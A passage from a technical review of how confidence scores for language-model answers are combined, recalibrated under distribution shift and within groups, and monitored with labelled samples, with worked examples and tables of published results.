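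In the table below, gains in ranking are better evidence than gains in ECE that combining signals added information. None of the four studies compares its combiner with the best single signal recalibrated on the same labelled answers, so the improvements in ECE could come largely from fitting the combiner to those answers.

| Study | Signals combined | Labelled answers for fitting | Change in ranking | Change in calibration |
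|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oehri and colleagues | Token probabilities, agreement, retrieval, verifiers | Number not given | AURC 12–25% lower on questions and 9–18% lower on code than simple thresholds | ECE 7–12% lower than Dirichlet or soft calibration, no absolute values |
| Del and colleagues | Agreement and stated confidence, two samples | None | AUROC up by 0.108 in mathematics and about 0.045 elsewhere, compared with stated confidence | Not measured |
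| Chauhan and colleagues | Token probabilities, agreement, stated confidence, self-check | About 700 for most datasets | AUROC up by 0.031 on average for short answers, compared with the best single signal | Lowest ECE in 29 of 32 settings, compared with uncalibrated signals |
| Bouchard and Chauhan | Agreement, judges, token probabilities for one model | About 800 | First or second on AUROC in four of six datasets with Gemini | Not measured |

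## When a fitted calibration stops holding

A calibration map stays accurate only while new answers with a given score are right as often as answers with that score were in the calibration set. This can stop being true if the questions, the model, its sampling settings, the verifier or the document index change after fitting.

A gap between average confidence and accuracy is a warning sign that the calibration map has failed. Accuracy can fall without opening such a gap. Suppose a map correctly assigns 0.9 confidence to easy questions and 0.6 to hard ones. If hard questions grow from 50 to 80 percent of the total, accuracy falls from 0.75 to 0.66, but average confidence also falls to 0.66, so the map needs no repair.

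| What changed | Signals that move | How the fault shows | What to refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of familiar question types | All, in step with accuracy | No gap opens if the map distinguishes the types | Nothing |
| More difficult questions, equally strong evidence | All, but less than accuracy | Confidence is too high by the same log-odds at every level | Intercept |
| New subject or language | Mainly the model's own signals | The gap varies with confidence, and AUROC often falls | Whole map |
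| Model version or prompt | All signals from the model | Scores jump on unchanged questions | Whole map or combiner |
| Sampling settings | Self-consistency, semantic entropy | Agreement changes more than accuracy does | Whole map or combiner |
| Verifier | Verdicts, reward scores | Scores change on stored answers | Whole map or combiner |
| Document index | Support, conflict, coverage, often the answers too | More searches find nothing or find contradictions | Nothing if only coverage changed, otherwise the whole map |

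Changing the sampling settings can change how often sampled answers agree without changing the most common answer. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives one single-token answer with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them, so the first rises to about 0.94. The most common answer is the same and no more likely to be right, but a calibration map fitted at temperature 1 would give it a higher confidence because more of the samples agree.

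A change in the verifier can be hard to notice. In the earlier example, the verifier passed 66 of 80 right answers and 4 of 20 wrong ones. If an update makes it pass 8 of the wrong ones, the pass rate rises only from 70 to 74 percent, but the share of passed answers that are right falls from 0.943 to 0.892. Running the new verifier on stored, labelled answers would reveal the drop.

After a model update, the old labels no longer apply, because the model's answers have changed. A calibrator may still work if the change is small. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) tested a calibrator on models trained differently from its original model. The calibrator improved ECE and AUROC at all three stages of one training method, but its results became less consistent at later stages of another. The paper suggests that the second method changed the model's internal representations more.

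### Correcting for a new base rate

If the questions become harder but the signals separate right from wrong answers as well as before, only the intercept needs to change. When accuracy moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ and the evidence keeps its strength, Bayes' rule gives

$$\operatorname{logit}p'=\operatorname{logit}p+\operatorname{logit}\pi'-\operatorname{logit}\pi.$$

Suppose accuracy falls from 0.68 to 0.50. A confidence of 0.80 has log-odds of 1.386, and 0.68 has log-odds of 0.754. The new log-odds are 1.386 + 0 − 0.754 = 0.633, so a stated 0.80 should become about 0.65. The same shift applies to all three groups in the 100-answer example:

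| Recalibrated confidence | Share of answers before | Share of answers after | Correct confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 50% | 45% | 0.65 |
| 0.60 | 30% | 32% | 0.41 |
| 0.50 | 20% | 23% | 0.32 |

Without the correction, average confidence would fall only from 0.68 to 0.67, while accuracy falls by 18 points, so tracking confidence alone would barely reveal the problem. Temperature scaling couldn't fix it, because the 0.60 confidence has to drop below 0.5 and temperature scaling can't move a confidence across that point.

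AUROC helps show whether this correction is enough, because it does not change when only the share of right answers changes. If AUROC clearly falls, the evidence has probably weakened too, and the whole map needs refitting.

The new accuracy usually has to come from fresh labels. With 100 labels, an estimate of 0.50 has a 95 percent interval of about 0.40 to 0.60, so a confidence of 0.80 could be corrected to anything from 0.56 to 0.74. An older method needs no labels. It uses the average confidence as the new accuracy, corrects every confidence, and repeats until the average stops changing. But it needs a lot of data when the signals are weak. In the 100-answer example, 1,000 unlabelled answers would give an estimate of the new accuracy only about as precise as 81 labelled ones would.

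The unlabelled method also depends on the evidence keeping its strength, which nobody can check without labels. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that no procedure can guarantee calibration from unlabelled new data without further assumptions. They describe two situations that look identical without labels, and any procedure has a calibration error of at least 0.25 in one of them.

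### Errors that cancel in a pooled score

A map can be perfectly calibrated over all answers and wrong for every group of them. Suppose retrieved documents support half the answers, and 90 percent of those are right. The other half have no support, and 60 percent are right. A map that ignores the documents gives every answer 0.75:

| Answers | Confidence | Share right | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| With document support | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.15 too low |
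| Without document support | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 too high |
| All | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Pooled ECE is zero. Giving the groups separate confidences of 0.90 and 0.60 lowers the Brier score from 0.1875 to 0.165.

The pooled map also becomes miscalibrated when the mix of answers changes. If the share of supported answers falls to 20 percent, accuracy falls to 0.66 and the single confidence of 0.75 is 0.09 too high. The separate confidences remain correct because accuracy within each group has not changed.

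Reweighting the old calibration set to match the new mix can also repair the pooled map. Here, each supported answer would get a weight of 0.4 and each unsupported one a weight of 1.6, which gives the correct overall figure of 0.66. Afrin and Shihab show that exact weights work if the probability of being right hasn't changed for any given input. Their method worked in controlled tests, but the weights they estimated from the words in the questions failed between real subjects. They attribute the failure to representing the text that way.

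Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found a real case of overconfidence and underconfidence canceling out. Among Qwen3-8B's answers to computer-security questions, those with confidence between 0.70 and 0.80 looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 0.761 and an accuracy of 0.747. But when the model's written reasoning considered several plausible answers, only 50.0 percent were right, compared with 90.6 percent of the rest. Average confidence was about 0.76 in both groups.

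### Calibration within groups

Two papers from 2024 applied calibration within groups to language models. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues) converts each question-and-answer pair to a numerical representation of its meaning, divides the pairs into non-overlapping groups of similar ones, and fits a separate calibration map in each group.

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, allow groups to overlap, so one answer can belong to both "mathematics" and "ambiguous question". They form groups by clustering prompts or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about them. If $g=1$ marks membership of a group, perfect multicalibration requires

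$$P(y=1\mid p,\;g=1)=p\quad\text{for every group and every confidence } p.$$

The basic algorithm starts with the confidence scores rounded to a grid. It finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest squared error, weighted by how common that combination is. It then replaces the confidence there with the share of answers that were correct, and repeats until the remaining errors are small. Because the groups overlap, correcting one can introduce errors in another, so the algorithm needs several rounds.

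Many of these combinations contain few answers, so the basic version overfits. Detommaso and colleagues therefore correct larger ranges of confidence at once, such as everything below 0.4, and replace the single shift with a Platt map. They stop when the Brier score on held-out answers no longer improves or when the next correction would affect too few answers. The table gives Brier scores averaged over four old models, with groups formed by clustering.

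| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 0.305 | 0.280 |
| Platt scaling, no groups | 0.228 | 0.201 |
| Logistic regression with group markers | 0.224 | 0.198 |
| Multicalibration, basic version | 0.252 | 0.208 |
| Multicalibration, improved version | 0.225 | 0.197 |

Most of the improvement comes from ordinary recalibration, and the basic version did worse than a Platt map with no groups. The improved version was hardly better than logistic regression with a marker for each group, and any combiner can include such markers. They make average confidence match accuracy in each group of the fitting data, but they don't ensure calibration at every confidence level.

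The benefit of using groups is clearer in a test on MMLU's 16 broad subjects, which the algorithm did not use as groups. The average squared calibration error per subject was 0.091 before calibration, 0.027 with the Platt map and 0.023 with improved multicalibration. Improved multicalibration had lower error than the Platt map in all 16 subjects, though often by very little.

Manggala and colleagues report larger gains. On MMLU, the average error within groups for Mistral's stated confidence fell from 0.639 to 0.258 with Platt scaling and to 0.149 with their best method. But they measured the error within the same groups they used for fitting, so this comparison favours their method.

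Fedorova and colleagues kept the topic groups and added groups based on the model's reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim. On four question sets, this lowered the Brier score by 4.5 to 15.0 percent compared with topic groups alone, while calibration error within topics stayed about the same. So the extra groups seem to have helped mainly by separating right answers from wrong ones, as a new signal in a combiner would.

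Language is another natural grouping. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) studied more than 100 languages and found that calibration differs systematically between English and the others.

### How group size limits the method

Small groups most need protection but provide the least data. If 75 percent of a group's answers at one confidence level are right, 75 labels give a 95 percent interval of about ±0.10, and 300 labels give ±0.05. Ten groups with five confidence levels each would need 3,750 labels for the ±0.10 interval.

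A guarantee for every group and level at once needs more labels. Manggala and colleagues calculate that keeping every error below 0.1 takes about 300 labels per bin with a calibration set of 1,000, which allows only three bins, and about 500 per bin with a set of 20,000. Their bound holds for any distribution of answers, so it is stricter than most applications need.

Multicalibration's guarantee is also weaker for small groups. The usual definition allows an average squared error of $\alpha/s$ in a group that makes up a share $s$ of all answers. With $\alpha=0.001$, the typical error can be 0.03 over all answers but 0.14 in a group that makes up 5 percent of them.

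Manggala and colleagues reduce the need for labels by fitting all the groups together:

$$P(y=1)=\sigma\bigl(B_0+U_s+(B_1+V_s)\,p\bigr)$$

All groups share the intercept $B_0$ and slope $B_1$, and $U_s$ and $V_s$ adjust them for group $s$. The fit shrinks these adjustments toward zero, most strongly in groups with few labels, so the smallest groups get nearly the common map.

None of these methods protects against questions unlike those in the calibration set. Detommaso and colleagues limit their guarantee to prompts from the same distribution as that set, and explicitly exclude prompts designed to cause errors.

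### Measurements on new subjects

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, measured how well calibration learned on mathematics carries over to other subjects. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers and calibrated stated confidence. In some runs, they fine-tuned the model beforehand on examples with a wide range of confidence values. They tested the model on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight in other subjects, including TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA.

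The table gives their results for what they call self-consistency. The answer is the most common one among several replies, and the confidence is the average confidence stated in the replies that give that answer, not the share of replies that give it.

| | Mathematics | Other subjects | Mathematics, with fine-tuning | Other subjects, with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share right | 0.709 | 0.448 | 0.723 | 0.472 |
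| ECE | 0.176 | 0.305 | 0.097 | 0.182 |
| Brier score | 0.131 | 0.306 | 0.114 | 0.228 |
| AUROC | 0.854 | 0.708 | 0.876 | 0.725 |

Fine-tuning lowered ECE by about the same proportion in mathematics and in other subjects, so ECE was still nearly twice as high in the other subjects. AUROC was also much lower there, so a base-rate correction alone would probably not be enough.

The averages conceal large differences between datasets. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, the model without the extra fine-tuning was 23 percent accurate, but its stated confidence was 52 points higher. Its Brier score was 0.438, worse than the 0.179 that a constant confidence of 0.233 would have scored. AUROC was still 0.70, so a post-hoc map fitted on labelled NQ-Open answers could recover useful confidences. These experiments retrained the model and did not test such a map.

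Afrin and Shihab tested how well post-hoc calibration maps transfer between domains. They used 13 judge models, mostly small, to score answers in eight domains, including mathematics, code and summaries. They then applied maps fitted on one domain to the others, for 1,176 transfers in all. The difference in accuracy between two domains poorly predicted how well a map would transfer, with a correlation of 0.25 (interval −0.09 to 0.55). The correlation fell to 0.09 for answers from a second model.

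A calibration map can fail in a new domain even when overall accuracy stays the same. Suppose a perfectly calibrated map assigns a confidence of 0.25 to half the answers and 0.75 to the other half, so overall accuracy is 0.50. In a new domain, the answers given 0.25 might be right 75 percent of the time, and those given 0.75 might be right 25 percent of the time. Overall accuracy is still 0.50, but every confidence is off by 0.50.

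Platt maps fitted on another domain did harm in 34 percent of transfers, compared with 9 percent for a temperature fitted on 16 labels from the new domain. The two maps also differ in flexibility, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of where the labels came from. Each Platt map was fitted on only 24 labelled answers, so noise in the original fit may have caused some of the harm.

Signals from inside the model also transfer poorly. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on internal activations, attention patterns and token probabilities from five models. AUROC fell when they moved a classifier to a new dataset, and fell more when the type of task changed too, for example from short factual answers to multiple choice. Raw activations were among the best inputs on familiar data but lost much of their lead on new data. Simpler summaries,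 such as the ten highest token probabilities, kept more of their performance. Larger classifiers generally transferred worse.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a similar reversal. When the language changed, its agreement-based method had an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. A variant that used token probabilities to predict agreement did well on familiar data, but did worse than the raw probabilities when moved between mathematics datasets. This is probably because the relation between token probability and agreement differs between datasets.

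A combiner may therefore need recalibration in a new subject even if it still ranks answers well there, as Chauhan and colleagues' combiners did on new datasets.

### A monitoring routine

The cheapest test with labels compares average confidence with accuracy on a random sample of recent answers. Calibration error can't be smaller than this gap. If $v$ is the average of $p(1-p)$, the number of labels needed to detect a gap $d$ four times out of five is about

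$$n=\frac{(z+0.84)^2\,v}{d^2},$$

where $z$ is the number of standard errors that triggers an alarm. With $v=0.2$, as in the 100-answer example, this gives:

| Gap | One check after a known change ($z=1.96$) | Repeated checks ($z=3$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 39 | 74 |
| 0.15 | 70 | 131 |
| 0.10 | 157 | 295 |
| 0.05 | 627 | 1,180 |

Repeated checks need the higher threshold because false alarms accumulate. With weekly checks on separate samples, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 0.93 at a threshold of 1.96 and 0.13 at a threshold of 3.

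Afrin and Shihab also tried a stricter rule that raises an alarm only when a transferred map has provably failed. With 1,024 labels, its power was 0.13, which is too low for routine monitoring. Even for a single map, with that many labels in each domain, the rule's allowance for sampling error totals 0.30, so it can't detect smaller gaps.

A practical routine has five steps:

1. Store about 300 questions with reference answers, the model's answers, all the signals and hand-checked labels. After any change to the model, prompt, sampling settings or index, run the questions again and compare the signals. After a change to the verifier or the judge that supplies labels, run it on the stored answers.
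2. Track the distribution of each signal in live use, and how often it is missing. This needs no labels and can reveal a technical change within hours, but it can't show whether the map is still calibrated.
3. Label about 160 random live answers after a known change, and about 300 per checking period otherwise. At 25 labels a week, collecting 300 takes 12 weeks, so a team that needs faster warnings has to label more.
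4. If there is a gap, use the labels to fit a new intercept and, separately, a new Platt map on the old confidence. Keep the intercept alone unless the Platt map has a lower log loss in cross-validation. An intercept needs roughly 100 to 150 labels. In the 100-answer example, detecting that the slope has halved takes about 460. Refitting a whole combiner usually takes several hundred, although Srey and colleagues found only modest gains beyond 128 to 256 labels for their classifiers.
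5. Test the repaired map on about 160 further labels before relying on it.

Important groups need their own samples, because random sampling would take about 3,100 labels to yield 157 from a group that makes up 5 percent of traffic. Weighting each group's gap by its share of traffic then gives the overall gap. Checking eight groups with 157 labels each takes about 1,260 labels. If that is too many, the groups whose errors do the most harm should come first.
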